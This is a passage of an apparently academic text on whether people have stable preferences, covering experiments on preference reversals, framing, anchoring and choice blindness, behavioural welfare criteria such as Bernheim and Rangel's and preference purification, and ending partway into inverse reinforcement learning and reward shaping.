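The best-known test of this prediction uses pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In each pair, the "P bet" gives a high probability of winning a modest sum, and the "$ bet" gives a lower probability of winning a larger one. This pair is typical:

| | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
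| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play one bet in a pair should ask more for it than for the other.

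The students chose the P bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the $ bet. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose a P bet. When students chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time.

Nobody won or lost money in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran one in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash. After a student named his price for a bet, the wheel produced a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the counteroffer, and otherwise he played it. A student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him, because a higher price might lose him a good offer and a lower one might make him sell for too little. The students still reversed in 56% of the cases where they chose the P bet.

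Lichtenstein and Slovic later circulated part of an interview with one student whose preference reversed. He had chosen between a nearly certain 400 points and an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points. He chose the safer bet all three times and always priced it at 400 points, but he priced the riskier bet at 500, then 650, then 550. His answers to each kind of question were fairly steady, but his choices conflicted with his prices. An experimenter could have sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one he preferred, and bought that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points each time, much as the job candidate lost her bribes to the dean.

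Careless mistakes can't explain the results. Suppose that in each pair a student truly prefers the P bet with probability $p$, and that he makes random errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which both answers favour the P bet, $d$ the share in which both favour the $ bet, and $b$ and $c$ the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

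The figures from the first experiment ($a = 0.085$, $b = 0.425$, $c = 0.031$, $d = 0.459$) make the right-hand side about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ can never be more than 0.25, so no value of $p$ fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's affected people's prices but not their choices. The difference between the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Several students recognised this in themselves, including one who said he had used "two different models" and wouldn't change either.

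Many economists suspected that the psychologists had used weak incentives or confused their participants. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments that they hoped would discredit the finding, at least for economics. They listed possible explanations, including indifference between the bets and distrust of psychologists, and designed their experiments to rule out as many as they could. The effect survived, as Collins and James (2015) note. Reversals were also more common among participants who played for money, but this increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the usual rate counts reversals only among choices of the P bet, and playing for money may change who chooses it. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

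The pricing procedure may cause some of the reversals. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that random counteroffers may fail to reveal a person's true price for a bet if she violates the independence axiom, as Allais's choosers do. Someone with a stable ranking of the bets could then appear to reverse it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because reversals were most common in the first experiment, which had no counteroffers.

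The problem also arises outside specially designed pairs of bets. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers and found that the estimates depended systematically on the measurement procedure.

### The same options in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, changed only the description of the options. They asked students to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths:

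| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | ⅓ chance that all 600 are saved, ⅔ chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | ⅓ chance that nobody dies, ⅔ chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

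The descriptions are arguably not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" is considering a better programme than Tversky and Kahneman intended. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied whether each description mentioned the good outcomes, the bad ones or both. They found that mismatched descriptions account for part of the effect. DeKay (2024) described a larger replication with 1,697 participants, which was published in a journal in 2026. The wording still affected the choices of the 477 participants who saw complete descriptions of the options. So the effect is real, although the original percentages probably exaggerate it.

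Tversky and Kahneman compared framing a choice in different ways to viewing mountains from different places. If one peak looks higher from the valley and another looks higher from the ridge, at least one impression is wrong, because mountains have true heights. When two framings produce different preferences, there may be no similar fact that makes either preference wrong.

In some cases, however, it is clear which answer is the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Added together, these give

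- a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.

The two rejected options together give

- a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The second combination is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% of the students picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. It seems that the first group also preferred more money to less, and that asking about the gain and the loss separately hid this preference. Tversky and Kahneman didn't think the disease problem could be settled this way. Someone who sees both versions and realises that their answers conflict may still not know which one to give up.

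According to query theory, a person decides by asking herself for reasons, first for one option and then for the other, and she finds more reasons for whichever she considers first. The wording of a question affects her choice partly by affecting this order. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order reduced the effect of wording from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. This suggests that people are working out an answer and not just reporting one. It doesn't quite prove this, since the order in which someone searches her memory might also affect how well she remembers a settled preference.

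### Arbitrary prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, and their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they ranked similar products consistently even though their prices were arbitrary.

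Further experiments used an unpleasant noise, because noises have no market price for people to remember and participants can hear exactly what they are pricing. In one, participants first considered whether they would listen to 30 seconds of the noise again for a given payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds.

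Ariely and colleagues concluded that the first price a person puts on something unfamiliar is partly arbitrary, but that she then tries to be consistent with it. Anyone who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, whatever price she had started from. This is a further reason to be careful with consistency tests such as Afriat's index, because a shopper could get a perfect score by remembering what she chose before.

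Later studies have found much weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the test and reported very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Another team of economists reported that it could not replicate the original results, but Uri, Joe and Leif argued that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original ones (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013).

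Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) report the clearest negative result in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. They gave 316 participants a bottle of wine and had each roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell at that price and then named the lowest price they would accept. The 20% of participants with the highest rolls asked only 7% more than the 20% with the lowest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original study, the top 20% had offered two to three times as much as the bottom 20%.

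Ioannidis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: people know roughly what wine is worth to them, and nobody could think that a die roll contained information about the bottle. The first reason doesn't explain why the business students' social security numbers affected their prices for wine. With only 55 students, the original study may have overestimated the effect. The noise experiments are harder to dismiss, but the keyboard prices don't show that all prices are arbitrary.

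### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues studied whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. Participants looked at two photographs of women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. According to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, the experimenters varied how similar the faces were and how long participants could look at them, from two seconds to as long as they wanted. UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the 120 participants noticed only 13% of the switches immediately and mentioned about 10% more later. In the remaining cases, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

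Participants who didn't report a switch may still have preferred one face, although some people have concluded that they had no real preference. They may have failed to notice the switch, or noticed it without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils during a similar experiment. The pupils dilated more when the researchers had made a switch, whether or not the participant reported it. They think that people often detect the switch but hesitate to say so. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Perhaps people find it easier to point out a wrong photograph to someone who has already made other mistakes.

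Pupil dilation doesn't show that a participant knew what had happened, so the two studies don't fully explain the original result, but they do make it weak evidence against the existence of preferences. The original result is better evidence against trusting the reasons people give. Someone who can sincerely explain a choice she never made might also be sincerely wrong about why she smokes.

### Constructed or discovered

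Paul Slovic, who ran the original betting experiments with Lichtenstein, argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, a person may have no price for a bet, or ranking of two health programmes, until she is asked. She then works out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can lead her to a different answer without either being a mistake.

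Plott drew a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people do have underlying preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar experiment may be impulsive, just as someone's first guess about which running shoes suit her may be wrong.

Both views predict odd first answers, and both allow people to become more consistent with practice. But Plott's view implies that people who start from different numbers or answer different kinds of question should end up with the same preferences, while Slovic's implies that they may end up with different ones, depending on where they started.

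Experiments with repeated markets provide some support for Plott. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had participants price bets in auctions over several rounds. Reversals became less common, and the usual kind no longer outnumbered the opposite kind, which suggests that the remaining reversals were mostly random error. But Ariely and colleagues point out that participants also adjusted their bids in response to the market price. If someone lowers her price for the $ bet because others are bidding less, she may be copying them without learning anything about what she wants.

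Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, largely avoid this difficulty. Their participants watched the bets being played before making any decisions, so they could learn about the bets without following a market. Those who chose the P bet then asked more for it, on average, than for the $ bet, as they should. The usual reversals became less common but still outnumbered the opposite ones. This is what one would expect if experience corrects only part of a pricing error.

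The noise experiments support Slovic's view. In one, Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid in auctions for the chance to be paid for listening to a noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents, and others $1. After nine rounds, bids within most groups had moved closer together, but the two kinds of group had not converged. The average payment for a noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. An economist who studied only one of these auctions would see prices settle and might take this as a sign that people had discovered their preferences.

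Trading also brought people's valuations closer together in the wine experiment, more so in groups of eight than in pairs. A defender of Plott could say that the traders were learning about the wine, since other people's offers are evidence of its quality. That defence doesn't work for the noise, because everyone had already heard it.

So practice and feedback do correct some mistakes, but nobody has shown that they generally lead people to a preference they had from the start. Plott could reply that nine rounds in a laboratory is too little practice. That is fair, but unless he says how much practice is enough, no experiment could count against his view. People also get little chance to practise many important decisions, such as choosing a career or a cancer treatment.

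### When there may be no preference to measure

People respond in different ways when they see that their answers conflict. Everyone who saw the two combined bets chose the better one, which is good evidence of a stable preference that the separate questions had measured badly. After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how they could lose points. The other two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. The first six had probably made an error by their own standards. The next three may have changed an answer only to avoid being exploited, so it is less clear what they discovered. The last two may have had no single ranking for choices and prices to measure.

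A person can also have a stable preference about one thing and none about something closely related. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices. If a student would certainly buy a wine at $5 and certainly refuse it at $30, an arbitrary number might determine her answer at $20. Her preferences would then have a gap, like those of the student who couldn't rank law against the clarinet, and she would form a preference about $20 only when asked. She could still act irrationally by her own standards if she paid $50.

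Starting numbers can also affect choices that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues asked people to choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. But when participants in another of the noise experiments ranked the noise among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus, their starting numbers didn't detectably affect its rank. They seem to have known roughly how much they disliked the noise, but not how to convert that dislike into dollars.

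Similarly, if a clinic asked Ana how much she would pay to stop smoking, her answer might depend on whether its leaflet mentioned $50 or $500, even if she definitely wanted to stop. The clinic would be wrong to infer that she had no preference about smoking. But suppose her choice to stop at all depended on which leaflet she read, and she still endorsed both choices after comparing the leaflets. An instrumentalist would then have no single ranking to judge her by, and an economist assessing whether a tobacco tax made her better off would have to decide which choice to count.

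## How economists judge welfare when choices conflict

Economists usually judge a policy by how far it gives people what they prefer, and they infer what people prefer from what they choose. This works only if a person's choices fit a single ranking of her options. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. A university that gave every student a mug instead of $5 in cash would therefore make the typical student better off by the sellers' valuation and worse off by the choosers'.

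Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that already having a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But that doesn't show whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low. Conflicts are easier to resolve when energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and an economist can safely assume that they would rather pay less. Economists have no such ranking, independent of people's choices, for mugs and money or for smoking and stopping.

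Asking people how happy they are doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) imagines Norma, who says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her choice took account of something she cares about that her answer left out. People's reports of their happiness also vary with what they happen to be thinking about, so they can conflict just as choices do.

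### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on the parts of a person's behaviour that don't conflict. They distinguish the options on a menu $X$ from the frame $d$, which covers anything about the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of a list. Write $C(X,d)$ for what the person is willing to choose from $X$ in frame $d$. She unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

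$$y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } X \text{ that contains both } x \text{ and } y, \text{ and every } d.$$

In other words, she never takes $y$ when she could have $x$.

Infante and colleagues have an example of a man called Joe, who takes whichever of fruit and cake a cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose the cafeteria also sells olives, which he never takes if he can have either of the others:

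| On offer | Joe's choice with fruit in front | Joe's choice with cake in front |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, olives | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, olives | Cake | Cake |
| All three | Fruit | Cake |

Let $x$ be fruit, $y$ cake and $z$ olives. Joe never takes olives when fruit or cake is available, so $x\,P^*\,z$ and $y\,P^*\,z$. But he takes cake over fruit in one frame and fruit over cake in the other, so neither $x\,P^*\,y$ nor $y\,P^*\,x$ holds. The cafeteria's director can conclude that Joe would be better off with fruit than with olives, but can't tell whether fruit would be better for him than cake.

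Joe chooses consistently within each frame and could face any menu in either. In cases like this, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion amounts to unanimity across frames. The director ranks one option above another only if Joe would choose it over the other in both frames.

Even when someone's choices are much less orderly than Joe's, the relation $P^*$ can't form a cycle. If a person unambiguously chose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, she could take nothing from a menu of all three, because each option would be ruled out by another. The job candidate with cyclic preferences took $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ in pairwise comparisons. Suppose she takes $A$ when all three contracts are on offer. Then $A\,P^*\,B$ and $B\,P^*\,C$, but $A$ and $C$ are unranked, because she takes each in some cases where the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion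 can rank more pairs of options than theirs without sometimes implying that a person could have done better than the option she took.

The result depends on what counts as part of the frame. Joe could say that cake at the front of the counter is a different option from cake at the back, as Maurice did with two ways of staying at home. His choices would then never conflict, but they would be useless as a guide to anything else. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so its colour belongs to the option. If a planner picks Joe's cake, it is no longer "chosen by Joe on an empty stomach", so that feature belongs to the frame. They accept that economists may draw the line elsewhere. Maurice's fear of looking like a coward is a difficult case. Staying at home isn't cowardly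 if somebody else decided it, so the test makes cowardice part of the frame, yet the fear is a sensible reason for his choices.

### What is left when the conflicts are large

When conflicts are small, the criterion still gives useful answers. In Bernheim's example, the price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on the frame. An economist can then say that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her. As the range narrows, the answer approaches the standard economic one.

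Large conflicts can leave almost nothing. Take the smoker with inconsistent preferences from the cigarette-tax model. If a plan gives her utility $u_t$ on the day $t$ days from now, its value to her today, $U$, is $u_0$ plus each later $u_t$ multiplied by $\beta\delta^t$. Let the worst possible day count as zero. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, if an economist counts every way of making the decision, including one day at a time, she unambiguously chooses plan $a$ over plan $b$ only when $W(a) > U(b)$, where

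$$W = \sum_{t\ge 0}(\beta\delta)^t u_t.$$

In $W$, the factor $\beta$ applies again for every day of delay. If $\beta$ is 0.95, a benefit 90 days away has about 1% of the weight in $W$ that it has in $U$. Most of the benefits of stopping smoking come years later, so even if the smoker would sign up today for a plan to stop, she would almost never unambiguously choose it over carrying on. Bernheim and Rangel concede that with such short periods, the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

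### Discarding mistakes

An economist can get more rankings from the same behaviour by discarding some of the choices. Suppose that when the cake is in front, the fruit sits in a dark corner and Joe mistakes it for a wax decoration. The director has good reason to ignore Joe's choices on those days. In the remaining choices, Joe never takes cake when fruit is available, so fruit ranks above cake. Discarding choices can add rankings of the form $x\,P^*\,y$ but never remove one, which makes it tempting to discard too many.

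Bernheim and Rangel would mainly discard choices in which the person misunderstands what is on offer. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer from that step that the visitors wanted to be hit. In earlier work, they argued similarly about addiction, drawing on neuroscience to claim that repeated drug use damages the system the brain uses to learn to predict rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user meets cues associated with the drug. If that is true of Ana, an economist should disregard the pack she buys when she smells smoke outside the shop and look at what she does away from such cues, like paying in advance for a course.

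Letting Ana decide which of her choices should count wouldn't settle the matter, just as asking whether she endorsed her words or her purchases didn't help. If she decides at night that her evening choices should prevail, she does so at a distance from the craving, and a defender of her morning choices would object to that distance.

Bernheim and Rangel's original justification for discarding mistakes had a gap. They wrote that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices, not because they reflect something else. On that view, it is unclear what a mistaken choice gets wrong. Bernheim's later paper fills the gap by treating only a person's judgements about ends as final. For example, Norma likes apples better than pears. She has looked inside a box of each, but she chooses the pears because she misremembers that box as holding bananas. Her choice is mistaken by her own judgement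 of which fruit is better.

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) sets out Bernheim's two-part test for a mistake. A choice is a mistake if the person relied on a description of her options that was inconsistent with the information available to her, and if she would have chosen differently without this error. Norma meets both conditions. The test avoids a circular argument that Bernheim finds elsewhere, in which economists identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences and then identify true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. But it needs evidence other than choices, such as what a person knew. Computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour also have to make assumptions about mistakes that they can't get from the behaviour alone.

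The test doesn't resolve every conflict. The students in the mug experiment knew what a mug was and how much money was on offer, so neither group's answers are mistakes, and the range from about $3 to $7 remains. An economist may be able to disregard Ana's purchases as mistakes if she thinks her brand is harmless despite the warning on the packet, but not if she knows the danger and wants the cigarette anyway.

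### Purifying preferences

Many behavioural economists have wanted a complete ranking. They treat the conflicts in a person's choices as a sign of error, try to work out what she would have chosen without error, and use that to measure her welfare. Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want planners to arrange choices, for instance by putting the fruit in front, so that people end up better off by their own judgement.

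Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a more exact method in 2001. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The doctor first fits the answers to prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. She then removes the extra weight on losses, replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones, and uses the patient's remaining utilities to pick the treatment with the highest expected utility.

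Infante and colleagues doubt that this corrects an error that anyone made. Prospect theory can explain Allais's choosers if the step from a 99% chance of a prize to certainty matters more to them than the step from 33% to 34%. With $w(p)$ for the weight that a person gives to probability $p$, the condition is

$$w(1) - w(0.99) > w(0.34) - w(0.33).$$

Such people choose *as if* they had false beliefs about the probabilities, even though the experimenter has just told them the probabilities and they could repeat them correctly. There is also no reason to think they were trying to calculate expected utility and failed.

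Infante and colleagues' criticism is milder if the doctor doesn't claim to have found preferences that her patient had all along. They accept that she might tidy up the patient's answers because she needs a usable model, much as an economist who studies where unemployed people live has to decide how to record someone with two homes. Nobody thinks the economist has discovered which one is the person's real home. Bleichrodt and his co-authors sometimes defend their method in similar terms, but the tidied answers no longer have the authority of the patient's own judgement.

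### Whether purification needs an inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences but fails to act on them because of inattention, bias and weak will. They say no psychological theory supports this picture. To explain why Joe takes the cake when it is at the front of the display, a psychologist needs to know how display affects attention and how attention affects the weight Joe gives to taste and health. Labelling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

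To test the picture, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows everything about what cake and fruit would do for him, but this may not settle whether the pleasure of the cake outweighs the benefits of the fruit. He also feels the same pull as Joe towards whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he gives in to it. If a perfectly rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could pick one arbitrarily, but his pick wouldn't show what Joe really prefers.

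Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is little evidence for them. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) He gives the example of a man who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can tell that health matters more to this man than sweets without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up.

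In a reply, also called *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purification assumes a capacity for error-free reasoning that would always produce the same ranking. They say they never meant that economists literally believe in an inner agent. In their version of Hausman's story, Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. He thinks that both health and small pleasures matter, and that he should sometimes stick to resolutions and sometimes be spontaneous. If we ask him which situation best represents his true self, his answer may depend on which one he is in.

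Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues respond that people rank certain bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. Neither procedure is obviously biased, so it is unclear which one an unbiased experiment would use.

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to define purified preferences without any inner agent. Beck argues that the critics assume a rational preference must come from a certain process of reasoning, whereas rationality can instead mean that a person's attitudes are coherent, however she came by them. Her purified preferences are then those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her own. Suppose someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and intends to choose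 cake. Replacing the last intention with an intention to choose fruit makes her attitudes coherent.

Beck acknowledges that she could also become coherent by giving up the intention to stay healthy, just as the ruler could give up his plan to stay in power. Each repair changes one attitude, so both are equally close to the person's original attitudes. Beck responds by treating coherent preferences as good evidence of a person's welfare, not as what her welfare consists in. When two repairs are equally close, other evidence can decide between them, such as the common knowledge that health is usually good for people.

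This seems to answer the charge that purification depends on bad psychology, but it doesn't show that each person has one set of purified preferences. The tie-breaker is also an outside view about what is good for people. It may be reasonable, but an economist who uses it no longer relies only on the person's own judgement. Abrahamson (2024) defends purification differently, arguing that even if true preferences sometimes depend on context, economists needn't give them up altogether as a standard.

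In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) makes the objection about uniqueness more general. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is correct and that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. Suppose you are choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute. The other is large and tacky, with a long commute, but it is close to nature. After a bad journey home you would choose the first, and after looking at landscape pictures in the estate agent's office you would choose the second. Even if you ought to settle on one ranking, it doesn't follow that there is already a particular ranking you ought to settle on. Until you settle on one, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for you.

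A vague desire can have the same effect. Suppose you want only that your flat's fittings be tasteful. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never makes the difference between a tasteful flat and a tacky one, so you should be indifferent to each replacement. But enough replacements together do make the difference, and you aren't indifferent to that. Consistent preferences would require a sharp boundary, and your desire doesn't include one. An economist who draws it for you therefore isn't correcting a mistake about what you want. Thoma concludes that purification is futile for people whose attitudes are vague, however good the economist's data. The remaining options are to allow gaps in the ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or to adopt a more objective idea of welfare that depends less on what people want.

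### Opportunity, and whether economists can avoid paternalism

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of the inner agent, thinks economists should stop ranking outcomes for people. His opportunity criterion, which Thoma summarises from his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), ranks only sets of options. A person is better off whenever she can have everything she could have before and something else as well. If a cafeteria that sold only fruit and olives starts selling cake too, Joe is better off, whatever he takes and however the cafeteria displays the food. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens, not to a planner who looks after them. Joe may know that displays influence him and still want the people who act for him to respect his choices.

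The criterion doesn't require Joe to have stable preferences, but it ranks very few changes. If the cafeteria replaces its fruit with cake, neither menu contains the other, so the criterion can't rank them. It also treats some changes that a person might welcome as losses. A cigarette tax, taken by itself, reduces what Ana can afford, so by this criterion it makes her worse off, even if it helps her quit and she is glad of it. (If the government returned the money to her, the criterion probably couldn't rank the change, because she could buy some things that she couldn't before but would have to give up others.) A voluntary scheme that let her ask shops not to sell her cigarettes would do better, since it would add an option that she needn't use.

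Thoma thinks Sugden gives up too soon on ranking outcomes. The question is whether economists can keep to the anti-paternalist ideal of deferring to a person's own view of what is good for her and overriding it only for the sake of others. Purification faces a dilemma. If purified preferences are supposed to be real states of mind, then everyone whose choices conflict is acting against her own better judgement, which isn't a plausible account of Allais's choosers. If they are only what a person would prefer in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Someone who knew everything might not want to read or learn, but that is no reason to think an ignorant person doesn't want to.

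Thoma's solution is to measure welfare by a person's desires about features such as taste, health and cost, not by the preferences between whole options that the person forms from those desires. If Joe chooses fruit over olives in every frame, this suggests that his desires determine how the two rank. If his choice between fruit and cake depends on the display, and he hasn't misunderstood his options, his desires probably don't determine a ranking, and the economist should leave the two unranked. On this interpretation, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't require an inner rational agent, and it can still rank outcomes that Sugden's can't.

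This seems the most defensible position in the debate, although it can overstate how much consistent choices reveal. If a shop displayed cake in front every day for years, Joe's choices there would never conflict, but only because he had never seen the other display. The criterion is reliable only if the economist knows, or can predict, what people would choose in a wide range of frames.

Thoma also points out that the position still allows one kind of paternalism, in which an economist overrules a person's choice of means in order to serve her ends. Suppose Ana wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up, and smokes because she believes that her brand is harmless. An economist who disregards her purchases is judging them by her own goal, but he is still overruling her. He can defend doing so if he normally defers to people because outsiders know little about what they want, since he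 knows more about cigarettes than about Ana's aims. His decision is harder to defend if he defers to people because their lives are theirs to run, since he would then need a reason to respect her mistakes about what is good for her but not her mistakes about how to get it.

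## Proofs about inferring goals from behaviour

An economist who wants to disregard Ana's mistakes first has to identify them, and her behaviour may not be enough to do that. To find out how much behaviour could ever reveal, computer scientists imagine an observer who already knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation, and ask whether he could work out what the agent wants.

### Rewards, policies and behavioural models

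In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an artificial agent a reward function, and the agent learns to behave in ways that earn a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. The agent's world consists of states, such as being outside the shop with an empty packet, and actions, such as going in. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to a new state $s'$, perhaps partly by chance, and receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. Its policy $\pi$ specifies what it does in each state. An ideally rational agent has a policy that maximises the expected value of

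$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The observer also needs a behavioural model, which specifies how an agent with a given reward function would act. He could assume that the agent always takes the best action. More often he assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that better actions are only more likely:

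$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\theta Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ measures how reliably it picks the better action.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a close variant of this model makes the same predictions as a model economists use to study sequences of choices. In the computer scientists' version, the agent chooses partly at random. In the economists' version, she always takes the option she likes best, but how much she likes each option varies from moment to moment in ways only she can see. If Ana walks past the shop one morning, the first model explains this by randomness in how she chooses, and the second by a passing change in what she wants. No record of her behaviour, however long, could be evidence for one model over the other.

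### What an ideal agent leaves open

Even an ideally rational agent doesn't reveal its whole reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, makes no difference to what it does. A less obvious change is potential shaping. The observer picks any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over the agent's whole life, the extra terms add up to

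$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because every term except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All policies start from the same state, so they all gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

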